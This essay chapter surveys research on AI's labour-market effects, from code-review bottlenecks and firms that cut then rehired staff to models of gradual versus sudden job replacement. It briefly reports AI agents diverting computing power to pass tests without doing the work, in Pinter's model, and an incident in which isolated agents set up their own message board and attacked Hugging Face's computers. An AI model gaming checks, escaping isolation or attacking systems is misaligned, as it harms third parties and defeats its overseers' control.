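*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 programmers at a software company for 28 months. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before it takes effect. The average per engineer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

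Some of that increase might have happened anyway. He and colleagues compared each programmer's output before and after they started using AI, allowed for changes that affected the whole company, and put the gain from AI at 46%. Two other methods, which compared adopters only with colleagues who had not started yet, gave gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. They argue that these methods understate a gain that grows as people use the tools more. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas it would have shrunk if people had simply split their work to meet the target.

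The gain was about 44% in code the company had started since 2022. In older code it was 12%, which could be due to chance. This fits the METR trial, in which programmers working on mature projects gained nothing.

The tools cost little compared with the people who used them. The company's spending on its main AI tool rose from $42 per programmer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or roughly $19 per pull request. But the company ran short of time for checking. Pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them rose by only half. The share that humans reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share they commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

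The company did much the same as the freight company that stops checking its forms, except that it replaced the checker with a cheaper machine. He and colleagues found no sign that this did much damage. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed about the same, and AI-written changes did not need more follow-up repairs than usual. But these records don't show breakdowns, or code that will be harder to maintain in five years, so the money the company saves on reviews now may lead to higher costs later.

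Other projects also accept a lot of unreviewed work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written for popular public projects, and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment. Where there was a discussion, AI agents wrote 72% of the comments.

### From faster work to profit

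A programmer who writes code twice as fast doesn't necessarily earn the company twice as much. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured AI's effect at each stage from writing code to publishing a finished program. They compared more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, with similar ones from a year earlier who had not adopted AI. Programmers who adopted all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, saved 180% more changes but worked on 50% more projects and released only 30% more versions of their programs.

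The difference greatly affects how many programmers a company can cut. If each one really produced 180% more, the company could dismiss 64% of them and still produce as much as before. If each releases 30% more, it can dismiss only 23%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to bottlenecks at the later stages, where people review the code, combine it and decide when it is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which means that more of one makes up very poorly for a lack of the other. As a simplified example, give the two equal weight and set both to 1 at the start:

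output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × effort^−3)^(−1/3)

If AI doubles the amount of code and people put no more effort into the next stage, output rises by 21%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise output by only 26%. This limit would disappear if machines also did the reviewing and releasing. The company that He and colleagues followed had already begun to hand its reviews over to machines.

Even a finished program earns nothing if nobody wants it. Demirer and colleagues also studied four large marketplaces for apps and other programs. The number of new apps had risen since the middle of 2025, sharply in Apple's store and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of the apps had almost no users. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or people need longer to discover the good ones.

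The gains seem to be growing. Epoch AI had AI models estimate how long each change to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, would have taken an engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, Codex's 41 main contributors finished more than 24 hours' worth of such work on 8% of the days they finished anything, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or worked differently.

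Surveys of companies show a similar gap between faster work and higher profits. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people conducted for the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June 2026. Of those who used AI at work, 80% said it had made them more productive. Only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier, and 6% credited it with at least 5% of that profit and called its value significant. One in five said running costs had limited their use of AI. The price of each token has fallen, but companies use so many more tokens that their bills have grown. Employers had also cut fewer jobs because of AI than they had predicted.

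These are the respondents' impressions, and few companies can measure how much of their profit comes from AI. Profits could also stay flat even when machines save money, because competition can force a company to pass the savings on to customers, as in the hammer story.

### Companies that cut staff and hired again

Some employers have replaced people too soon. Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls, then restored them weeks later, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*. Call volumes had risen instead of falling. Quartz (2026) reports that the bank admitted it "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". In the formula's terms, the bank had overestimated how many calls the system would handle, and it could reverse the mistake cheaply because the staff had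 barely left.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had claimed that its chatbot could do the work of hundreds of customer service agents. In 2025 it began recruiting people again, and its chief executive said the cost-cutting had gone too far. But Fortune (2025) reported that the company was hiring freelance agents and still not replacing employees who left other departments. According to IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire Staff Quickly*, the chatbot still handled routine questions, while people took the complicated ones. The company gave people back the tasks on which mistakes were expensive.

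Ford, often cited as a third example, hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers over three years after AI tools for quality control had disappointed. Some were former employees and others came from its suppliers. IBTimes UK notes that Ford never said it had dismissed these engineers because of AI. Charles Poon, who heads vehicle hardware engineering, said in Quartz (2026) that Ford had mistakenly thought it could feed its design requirements into AI and get a high-quality product. Many of its most experienced engineers had left before anyone could use what they knew. *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the veterans' job includes training younger staff. Ford still uses the AI tools and credits them with some of its improvement in quality.

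IBM is a weaker example of a company needing its replaced staff back than headlines suggest. Quartz reports that IBM's AI system for human resources handled about 94% of requests, and that the other 6% included questions that called for ethical judgement. IBM then announced that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States, but the new jobs are spread across the company, so they don't show that it needed its human resources staff back. If a machine can recognise the 6% and pass them to a person, it saves a lot of money. At the freight company's prices, a request would cost an average of $2 for the machine plus 6% of $30 for the person, or $3.80 instead of $30. The saving would be smaller if the difficult requests took much longer than the others, or if the machine confidently answered some of them wrongly.

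Nobody knows how common these reversals are, according to KSL's *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back*, and companies have reason to keep them quiet. Surveys give high figures:

- The staffing firm Robert Half asked 2,000 American hiring managers, and 32% said their organisation had cut a role mainly because of AI or automation and later rehired for it.
- Careerminds, which advises companies on layoffs, found that about a third of companies that had made AI layoffs rehired between 25% and 50% of the roles, and that another 36% rehired more than half, as The Washington Times (2026) reports.
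- SHL, which sells tests for job applicants, found that nearly one in five American workers said they had lost a job to AI and then received an invitation to return, according to People Matters' *Nearly 1 in 5 workers laid off due to AI are asked to return*.

All three firms sell services to employers who hire or dismiss people, and the SHL figure is hard to believe as a description of the American workforce. Staff records suggest that few laid-off workers return. Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) reports that Visier, a data company, analyzed 2.4 million employees at 142 companies and found that about 5.3% of those laid off for any reason went back to the same employer. Both kinds of figure can be right, because a company that cuts 100 jobs and refills five counts as having rehired, even though 95 people are still out. Visier's figure also excludes any roles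 that employers refilled with new people.

### Costs that better models would remove

Whether these reversals will last depends on which part of the employer's calculation was wrong. Among managers who told Robert Half that they had rehired, 40% cited knowledge of the organisation that AI could not replace, 38% said the work had needed more human oversight or quality control than planned, and 35% said productivity had improved less than they expected. Managers could give more than one reason.

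Better models would solve most of the productivity problem and much of the oversight problem. The freight company's break-even point depends heavily on how reliable the machine is. If the share of forms with mistakes falls from 4% to 3%, the machine with a checker is cheaper than the clerk unless a mistake costs more than $1,100. At 2% the threshold rises to $2,200, so the company would save money by using the machine for fresh food forms too. Once the machine makes no more mistakes than the clerk, it is cheaper however much a mistake costs. An employer that hired its clerks back because of today's failure rate might dismiss them again in two years. Replacing workers would take longer to become worthwhile for long tasks, because agents fail more often on them.

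Knowledge of the organisation is harder to replace, because much of it exists only in people's heads. A quality engineer may remember that one supplier's seals crack in cold weather. If nobody wrote this down, even a better model can't learn it from the company's documents. The company could ask her to record what she knows before she leaves, or have the AI system observe her work for a year. If it dismisses her first, it will have to rediscover the problem when more seals crack. A manager who compares costs only task by task will miss the cost of losing her knowledge, and so will tend to replace her too early.

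The loss of workers' know-how may not hurt a company forever. After running on machines for ten years, a company will have ten years of records of what the machines did, which new human employees would find hard to match. Lost know-how is therefore a strong reason to replace workers slowly at first, but a weaker reason to think that a company will never replace them.

Improving the machine doesn't reduce the costs that the law imposes. Suppose the law requires a licensed customs broker to sign every form, which takes $25 worth of her time. A machine that makes no more mistakes than the clerk would then save only $3 a form, and no improvement to it could raise the saving above $5 plus the cost of the clerk's own mistakes. A legislature could repeal the rule, and the freight company would have a reason to ask for the repeal.

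### Payroll taxes and equipment

Each dollar that a tax adds to the clerk's cost raises the break-even point by about $33. If $3 of her $30 is payroll tax, abolishing the tax would lower the break-even point from $733 to $633. Between those two figures, the company uses a machine only because it pays payroll tax on the clerk and not on the machine.

Governments generally tax work more heavily than machines. In 2020 the economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% but equipment and software at only about 5%. This is partly because companies can often deduct the price of equipment from their taxable profit when they buy it, before it wears out. Suppose a company buys a robot for $100,000 and pays 21% tax on profits. If it can deduct the whole price now, it saves $21,000 in tax immediately. If it has to spread the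 deduction over five years, it saves $4,200 in each of those years, starting now, which is worth about $18,100 today to a company that can earn 8% a year elsewhere. Deducting the whole price immediately is worth about $2,900 more, or 3% of the robot's price.

That is a small advantage compared with a monthly payroll tax. It also matters more for robots than for AI agents, because a company that rents an agent by the token can deduct each bill right away, just as it deducts wages. A government that wanted to stop favouring machines would therefore achieve more by cutting taxes on employment than by changing the rules for equipment, though it would have to replace the lost revenue.

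### The cost of dismissing people and taking them back

Severance pay and notice periods are one-time costs. If the clerk fills in 2,000 forms a year and each delay costs $500, the company saves $14,000 a year by using the machine with a checker. If it has to pay her six months' wages, or $30,000, to leave, it needs more than two years to recover the money. A better machine may be on sale by then, but the company pays the severance whichever machine it buys. It can avoid the payment by waiting until she resigns and not hiring a successor, as Klarna has done in most of its departments. Dismissal rules therefore protect people who already have jobs better than people looking for their first one. The rules may even make a company less willing to hire, since a machine is easier to get rid of than an employee.

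Dismissal procedures can matter as much as money. In the Commonwealth Bank case, the employees' union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal and said the bank was asking staff to work overtime while claiming it no longer needed their colleagues. In most American states, an employer can usually dismiss people without giving a reason, so nobody outside the company would have had reason to check the bank's figures.

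A company that dismisses a worker and later wants her back may have to raise her pay. In the SHL survey, nearly half of the American workers said they would want a significant pay rise before going back, and 43% wanted a written guarantee of job security. Suppose the freight company dismisses its clerk, finds after a year that it was wrong, and persuades her to return for 10% more. It has spent $30,000 on severance to save at most $14,000, and now pays $6,000 a year more than before. If this is a serious risk, it makes sense to test the machine for some months while she is still there.

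### Who pays for the mistakes

A company counts only the losses it bears itself. Suppose each faulty customs form costs the freight company $500 and its customers another $1,500, which they can't recover. The company goes by the $500 row of the table and uses the machine without a checker, which saves it $8 a form compared with the clerk. But four more forms in every hundred now go wrong, which costs the customers an average of $60 more per form. If the customers could recover their losses from the company, it would go by the $2,000 row and keep the clerk.

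Liability law affects which tasks are worth automating. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a chatbot that had told a passenger he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Air Canada had to pay about 800 Canadian dollars, too little to persuade an airline to hire more agents. Giving thousands of passengers the same wrong answer could cost far more, and copies of one AI system are more likely than a thousand employees to make the same mistake. But few customers would sue over a few hundred dollars, so companies may avoid much of the cost of small errors.

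Liability is harder to assign when many companies cause the harm together. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) models an economy in which AI agents may divert computing power from their owners' business to something else, such as passing a test without doing the work. The more computing power the agents divert in total, the greater the risk of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's output. Each owner ignores its own contribution because it is too small to affect that risk, and under some conditions owners install more AI than is good for them as a group. With two industries, they can instead install too little, because more AI in one can make useful work more profitable for agents in the other.

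In Pinter's model, owners can also pay to have the AI's work checked. If every firm checks more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which cancels part of the benefit. Firms can all gain if they together move a little money from buying AI to checking it, but no single firm has an incentive to start, for much the same reason that the freight company dropped its checker. Pinter took his numbers from the guesses of AI models, under which the danger is fairly low for now. His model is more useful for explaining why firms check too little than for estimating the damage.

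### Replacing people for almost no gain

A small cost advantage is enough for a machine to replace a worker. If a mistake costs the freight company $700, each form costs $37 with the clerk and $36 with the machine and its checker, so the company saves $1 per form by replacing her. For each form, the clerk loses $27 in pay, and if she finds no other work, the government loses the $3 payroll tax.

Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies like this "so-so". They argue that automation takes work away from people but also makes goods cheaper, so customers can spend the savings on other things that people produce. Cutting the cost of a form from $37 to $5 frees $32 for other spending, while cutting it to $36 displaces the same clerk and frees only $1. Workers are most at risk from machines that are only just good enough to replace them, and payroll taxes and weak liability rules make these machines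 profitable. Banerjee and Singh cite the same two economists' related argument that current incentives may direct AI research towards excessive automation and away from creating new tasks for people.

Some companies replace people without even this small gain. Fortune cites an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, who said only one in four AI projects had delivered the promised return. Yet 64% said the risk of falling behind made them invest in some technologies before they clearly understood their value. Investors can add to the pressure. Lucy Beaumont of SHL told KSL that shareholders may love job cuts that the company later has to reverse quietly.

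Competition should eventually correct the worst of these decisions. A freight company that uses the machine for fresh food loses at least $38 a form compared with a rival that kept its clerks, and it will have to rehire its own clerks or lose its customers. But if the difference is only $1 a form either way, a company can make the wrong choice for years without anyone noticing. A tax rule or the chief executive's fear of seeming old-fashioned can then decide whether clerks keep their jobs.

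## Whether replacement would be gradual or sudden

Even if a machine would save money, we can't tell from its price how soon it will replace a worker. A freight company might take ten years to replace its clerks, or it might lose all its customers within two years to a new company that never hired clerks. The pace matters because people who expect humans to stay in charge, such as Davidson and Jedlička, count on there being time to respond while workers and voters still have power.

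### The case for slow change

The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the economy greatly but over decades. A better AI model has no economic effect until someone turns it into a product, people learn to use the product, and organisations rearrange their work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each stage has its own speed limit, and that the later ones depend on how fast people and institutions can change.

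Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a review for the Carnegie Endowment, calls people who hold such views "the patient" and groups their reasons into three gaps, one of which is in what AI can do. An employee who is told they filled in a form wrongly does better the next time, but an AI model doesn't learn from its work in this way. In March 2026, the best system tested on a set of freelance projects, each several days' work for a person, matched the human standard on only about 4% of them.

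Reliability is another gap. Narayanan and Kapoor found that nearly two years of rapid progress in ability had made models only modestly more reliable. If a system is right 99% of the time but nobody knows when it will be wrong, someone may still have to check everything. Tawil gives this as one reason self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop.

Slow adoption could delay replacement even after AI can do the work. A company's data may be scattered across dozens of old programs that don't work together. Licensing rules restrict who may practise medicine or law, and courts have not settled who is liable for many kinds of AI error. Factories took more than forty years to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners had to redesign the factory floor.

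Evidence about what AI can't do goes out of date quickly. Tawil cites ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out. The best AI model scored less than 1% when the test came out in March 2026. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% under standard conditions, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. The adoption gap is a better reason to expect slow change, because improving a model doesn't by itself change licensing laws or make hospitals trust it.

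### The case for fast change

Unlike electric motors, AI agents don't require a new building. The freight company already has computers and an internet connection, and an agent could fill in customs forms through the same website as the clerk. Agents can also write some of the software that connects them to a company's old programs.

Tawil calls people who expect fast change "the alarmed". They point to tests such as OpenAI's GDPval, which uses real work from 44 occupations, in tasks that take professionals an average of seven hours. On a subset of 220 tasks, expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, as good as or better than a professional's 83% of the time. That is much higher than the 4% on freelance projects, but those projects need days of work with many chances to go wrong, whereas each GDPval task is one piece of work with a clear brief. Most jobs include both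 short, clearly defined tasks and longer projects.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. His company sells such systems, so he has an interest in people believing this, but his reasons don't depend on that interest. Earlier machines improved over decades, affected one sector at a time and left people with work such as loading the machines. AI has improved within a few years and affects many professions at once, so a paralegal who loses her job may find that similar professions have stopped hiring too.

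New companies weaken the argument that slow adoption would make replacement gradual. A forty-year-old freight company may need a decade to reorganise around AI, but a start-up can be built around it from the beginning. If the start-up can do the same work for less, the old company's clerks lose their jobs even if their employer never adopts AI. The speed of replacement would then depend on how fast such start-ups could grow.

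### From automated tasks to lost jobs

Edhan and Hellman provide a simple formula for how many jobs machines could take over completely. Suppose that machines can do a share b of all tasks, and that a job has n core tasks, all of which a machine must be able to do before it can replace the person. If the tasks in a job are independent of each other, the chance that machines can do the whole job is

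b^n

A high share of automated tasks can therefore leave many jobs in human hands:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Ten-task jobs they can do completely | Twenty-task jobs they can do completely |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | almost none |
| 80% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |

The formula helps explain why impressive AI systems have so far replaced few people, but it doesn't imply that jobs would disappear gradually. Suppose that machines could do half of all tasks today and learned another 5% each year. After eight years, they could do only 12% of twenty-task jobs. They would take over the other 88% over the next two years, including 64% in the second. Steady technical progress could thus replace few jobs for years and then most of them suddenly, and the early years would look the same as the start of a gradual change.

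Average pay might not provide any warning either. Edhan and Hellman find that when machines can do nearly everything, each further advance reduces the number of human jobs and the total pay for human work in the same proportion. Average pay in the remaining jobs can then hold steady or even rise while fewer and fewer people have jobs.

The formula may be too reassuring, because it counts a job as safe if a person still has to do one part of it. Suppose twenty clerks each have twenty equally long tasks, and machines take over nineteen of each clerk's tasks. The company could give the remaining twenty tasks to one clerk and dismiss the other nineteen. It would keep more clerks only if demand grew a lot or the tasks were hard to separate.

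The result also changes if tasks aren't independent. Imagine 100 jobs with twenty tasks each, or 2,000 tasks in total. If machines can do 95% of them, people still have to do 100. How many jobs machines can do completely depends on where those 100 tasks are:

- If they are scattered at random, machines can do about 36 of the jobs.
- If they all belong to the same five jobs, machines can do the other 95.
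- If every job contains exactly one of them, machines can't do any of the jobs.

In the last case, if all 100 tasks are of the same kind, such as calming an angry customer, a single new ability would put all 100 seemingly safe jobs at risk at once. Real jobs combine both patterns to some degree. The tasks within a translator's job are similar, so machines may learn most of them together. Many different jobs also share tasks that are hard for machines, such as handling objects or taking responsibility for a decision. A breakthrough on one of these could affect much of the economy at once.

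### How workers' savings could slow automation

Automation could also slow itself down, because workers' savings pay for some of the new machines, and those savings shrink as workers lose wages. This effect ends at Edhan and Hellman's breakaway point, when owners' savings alone cover the cost of the machines.

Breakaway can happen while people still do many of the tasks, and an economy could automate nearly everything and still need workers' savings. Edhan and Hellman show that investors may start to rely less on these savings while using them is still profitable, because they expect wages to fall.

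Breakaway also does not have to last. Suppose owners save $300 billion a year and continuing to automate costs $295 billion. If the next advance raises their savings to $305 billion but the annual cost to $310 billion, they need workers' money again. In the simplest version of the model, automating another 1% of all tasks costs ten times as much when machines already do 99% of tasks as it does at 90%. This would slow the last stage of automation, when most of the job losses occur under the task formula. But the need for workers' savings probably would not slow automation much in a country where most workers save little and profits already pay for much of the investment.

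### Why a human team can beat a better AI

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) presents a model in which replacement can be gradual or sudden. All three authors work at Google DeepMind, an AI company, and they stress that their results follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model covers firms as well as individual workers, because customers buy from the cheapest firm, regardless of which worker scores highest on a test.

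They distinguish between competence and coordination. Competence is how well a worker does tasks such as coding. Coordination is how well a worker works with others, which determines how large a firm can grow before it becomes less efficient. Their example has fourteen people:

| Role | Number of people | Coding skill | Writing skill | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 6 | 9 | 1 | 0.75 |
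| Writer | 6 | 1 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Coordinator | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |

The product, such as software with a manual, needs both skills, and weakness in one holds the firm back. A firm's competence is therefore

2 / (1/average coding + 1/average writing)

A coder working alone scores only 1.8 because her writing is so poor. A writer alone also scores 1.8, and a coordinator scores 1. But a coder and a writer working as a team average 5 in each skill, so they score 5. An AI system with a skill of 3 in both would beat each of the fourteen people individually but lose to a team of the same size with equal numbers of coders and writers. Adding copies of the AI would not raise its score, because every copy has the same weaknesses.

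Coordination determines the best size for a firm. In a larger firm, people can divide the work more finely, but they also spend more time in meetings and lose more information when work changes hands. In the example, output per person is highest when the number of workers is

1.75 / (1 − coordination) − 1

The best team size is six people when coordination is 0.75, but it would be 34 at 0.95 and 174 at 0.99. The two coordinators would score lowest on any test of coding or writing, but total output rises by 10% when one of them joins each team of six.

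Once the measure of coordination passes 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker, so there is no best firm size. People can't reach this level because their attention is limited and they have their own careers to consider. AI systems might, because copies of one model can share everything they know and pursue the same goal. In a large enough market, a single AI firm would then supply almost everything. Imas and colleagues add that regulation, limited capacity or competition between AI providers would probably prevent this in practice.

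Before then, AI can hurt workers without taking their jobs. In the model, adding AI that only matches the average person in competence and coordination leaves all fourteen people employed, but the pay of coders and writers falls by 30% because AI firms lower the price of what they sell. If AI then becomes better than everyone at both tasks without improving at coordination, the human coordinators earn more than the coders and writers. If AI instead becomes good enough at coordination to pass 1, some coordinators lose their jobs, while coders and writers keep working in a small market where a giant firm has no advantage.

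### Gradual inside firms, sudden between them

To show how people lose their jobs, Imas and colleagues change the example so that a person can earn 1 outside these firms and running one copy of the AI also costs 1. They then improve the AI in two ways.

One version of the model starts with a firm that employs both people and AI, then slowly raises the AI's skill at coding and writing from 3 to 3.4. As the AI improves, the number of human coders and writers falls smoothly from 4.58 (the model allows fractions of a worker) to zero when the AI's skill reaches about 3.3.

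The other version holds the AI's skill at 4 and raises its coordination from 0.80. The twelve coders and writers work in all-human firms, which compete with all-AI firms. A worker in an all-human firm produces 13.8 units. By the paper's formula, each copy in an all-AI firm produces 12.2 units when its coordination is 0.80, 13.7 at 0.85 and about 14.1 at 0.86. All twelve people keep their jobs until the AI firms catch up. Immediately afterwards, the AI firms are cheaper and the human firms disappear, so employment drops from twelve to zero.

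The AI in this second version is still worse at the work than the human team, which has a competence of 5. It outcompetes the team because its firms can grow larger, and it does so long before its coordination reaches 1. A test of individual skill would have shown no change when everyone lost their jobs. People would have had a little warning from their pay. By the same arithmetic, they could earn roughly 13% more in their firms than outside them when the AI's coordination was 0.80, and this advantage would have disappeared by the time the firms closed.

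Whether replacement is gradual or sudden depends on how well people and AI work together. If mixed firms do better than the average of an all-human firm and an all-AI firm, firms profit from keeping some people, and the number of people they employ falls gradually. If mixed firms do worse than that average, people and AI end up in separate firms, and one kind of firm can drive out the other. Which case applies can change as AI improves, so an economy might lose jobs slowly for years and then lose the rest quickly.

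"Sudden" here means that a small improvement in AI has a large effect, even if that effect takes time. Human firms would still have loyal customers and contracts, and some could survive on savings for a while. Industries would also reach the tipping point at different times, which would spread the economy's losses over a longer period, though a single profession could still collapse quickly.

Current AI agents seem to coordinate poorly. Imas and colleagues cite estimates that doubling the number of agents on a task raises output by only about 40% to 60%. This corresponds to a coordination value between 0.48 and 0.68 on the model's scale. The human firms closed at 0.85, which is well above that range, but that threshold comes from invented numbers. The estimates also leave out the time saved when many agents work at once, which is often the reason to use several.

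Imas and colleagues treat OpenAI's accident in July 2026 as another sign of poor coordination. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated set up their own message board, and some 700 of them attacked the computers of the company Hugging Face instead of doing their assigned tasks. This was a serious failure of control for OpenAI. But hundreds of agents worked together without anyone planning it, so the accident is also a reason to doubt that poor coordination will last.

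Online freelance work has come closest to sudden replacement so far. Freelancers work alone, so they don't benefit from teammates with complementary skills. After AI models became available, there were fewer jobs on freelance platforms, freelancers earned less, and the remaining jobs were more complex.

### How many firms use AI

Most American businesses still don't use AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% did from December 2025 to May 2026. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which charts the same survey, shows the share rising from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% around the start of October 2026. If it continued to rise by about eight percentage points a year, it would not reach 90% until 2034.

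Earlier figures aren't comparable because until November 2025 the survey asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", whereas it now asks about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reported in late 2025, using data from the old question, that use had stalled and was falling sharply among the largest firms. Willison's chart in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) shows that use has since risen in firms of every size and has reached about 41% of those with at least 250 employees. The stall was therefore either brief or partly a result of the old question.

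Firms can also use AI without replacing people. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 66% of firms with AI used it only to help people with their tasks. Just 2% of firms reported employing fewer people because of AI. Such cuts were more common among firms that used AI in more parts of the business and invested more in it. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the share of firms making cuts could grow as firms use AI more widely.

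Estimates of AI adoption depend on whom a survey asks. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the Census figure of about 18% of firms at the end of 2025 with a survey in which about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of their firms used AI. Nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

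Firms have become fairly good at predicting their own use of AI. According to a U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis comparison reported by TechInformed, just over 20% of businesses expected in late 2025 to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it by then. In 2023, businesses had expected much faster growth than they achieved. But these forecasts cover only the near future, and an executive who correctly predicts her firm's use of AI could still fail to foresee a new competitor that undercuts the firm.

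The pace looks similar outside the United States. About 20% of firms in the OECD's mostly rich member countries used AI in 2025, according to *ИИ играет по-крупному*, an article about an OECD report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The OECD projects that the share will reach about 45% by 2030, and more than 80% among large firms.

A small group of businesses is moving much faster than the average. Inc. Russia reports data from Ramp, a company that tracks payments by more than 85,000 American businesses. In October 2026, the median business spent about $16 per employee on AI. Among the 1% that spent the most, the median was $10,200 per employee for the month, which is as much as many of them would pay a worker. Ramp's customers are not typical of American business, but the figures are consistent with most firms changing slowly while a few reorganise completely. Change can also be quick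 within one kind of work. Customer support's share of the AI spending that Ramp could classify rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October.

Together, these surveys suggest that change has been gradual so far. They are weaker evidence about what comes next, because the task formula and the DeepMind model also predict few job losses and slow adoption in the years before a sudden change.

### Young workers and hiring

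Employers can replace people without dismissing anyone, by not hiring. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that small firms were about four times as likely to have skipped a hire because of AI as to have laid someone off. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers small businesses that used AI and had taken part in a Goldman Sachs training programme. Of these, 84% said AI had not changed their workforce, 6% had cut staff and 5% had added some. The 84% may well include owners who had decided not to hire because of AI.

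A company that stops hiring can shrink quickly if its staff leave often. If a tenth leave each year and none are replaced, the workforce takes more than six years to halve. If a third leave each year, as in some call centres, it takes less than two. People who already have jobs may hardly notice, but the change is abrupt for those looking for their first job.

The best-known evidence that replacement has begun comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford, who studied records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. In the November 2025 version of their paper, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022. Older workers in the same jobs saw no such decline. The actual fall among young workers depends on how employment changed in the less exposed jobs. If it had grown by 5% there,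 a relative decline of 16% would mean an actual fall of about 12%.

Critics doubt that AI caused the decline. Technology companies had hired unusually many people by 2022, and interest rates then rose sharply, so young programmers would have had a hard time anyway. The decline also began before most firms used AI much. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tried to rule out such causes by comparing jobs more and less exposed to AI within the same firm, so that a shock to the whole firm would affect both. This removes much of the problem, but a firm short of money might still cut its junior programmers first.

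In October 2025, researchers at Yale's Budget Lab reported that the mix of occupations across the whole labour market was changing only slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet spread, and that the change had started before ChatGPT. This is good evidence against a general upheaval, but it doesn't contradict the Stanford result, because young people in jobs exposed to AI are too small a group to have much effect on the total.

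Newer studies mostly find a decline in employment among beginners. Imas and colleagues cite several, including an August 2026 revision of the Stanford paper, which find that junior employment in exposed occupations has fallen by 7.7% to 19%. Most of the fall came from reduced hiring. Starting pay fell by 4.2%, while the employment and pay of senior staff held steady or rose. Imas and colleagues explain this with a model in which beginners mostly have the skills AI can match, while senior staff are also better at coordinating. If the model is right, senior staff could also lose work if AI gets better at coordination.

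### Forecasts of full automation

Forecasts of full automation depend heavily on how the question is worded. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some of the researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

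Other respondents were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance only by 2116. Both questions concerned what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt, and excluded work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

The two dates for a 50% chance, one for tasks and one for occupations, are 69 years apart. The task formula can't explain the gap, because occupations are made up of tasks, and once machines can do 100% of tasks they can do 100% of jobs of any length. A more likely reason is that people had different things in mind when they answered the two questions. Before the question about occupations, the survey had asked them to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

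The answers also change quickly. A similar survey a year earlier gave 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. An estimate that moves by 48 years in one year is weak evidence for any particular date. The researchers also answered before AI agents could do most of what they do now, and their expertise in building AI doesn't make them experts on how firms adopt it.

Economists tend to expect less change, at least in the near future. Tawil cites a survey in which academic economists expected AI to become much more capable by 2030 but did not expect "dramatically different economic outcomes". The economists may be right about 2030 even if the AI researchers are right about 2047, because a machine that can do a job still has to reach the people who would use it, and it also needs a body if the job involves moving objects.

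## When robots could do the physical work

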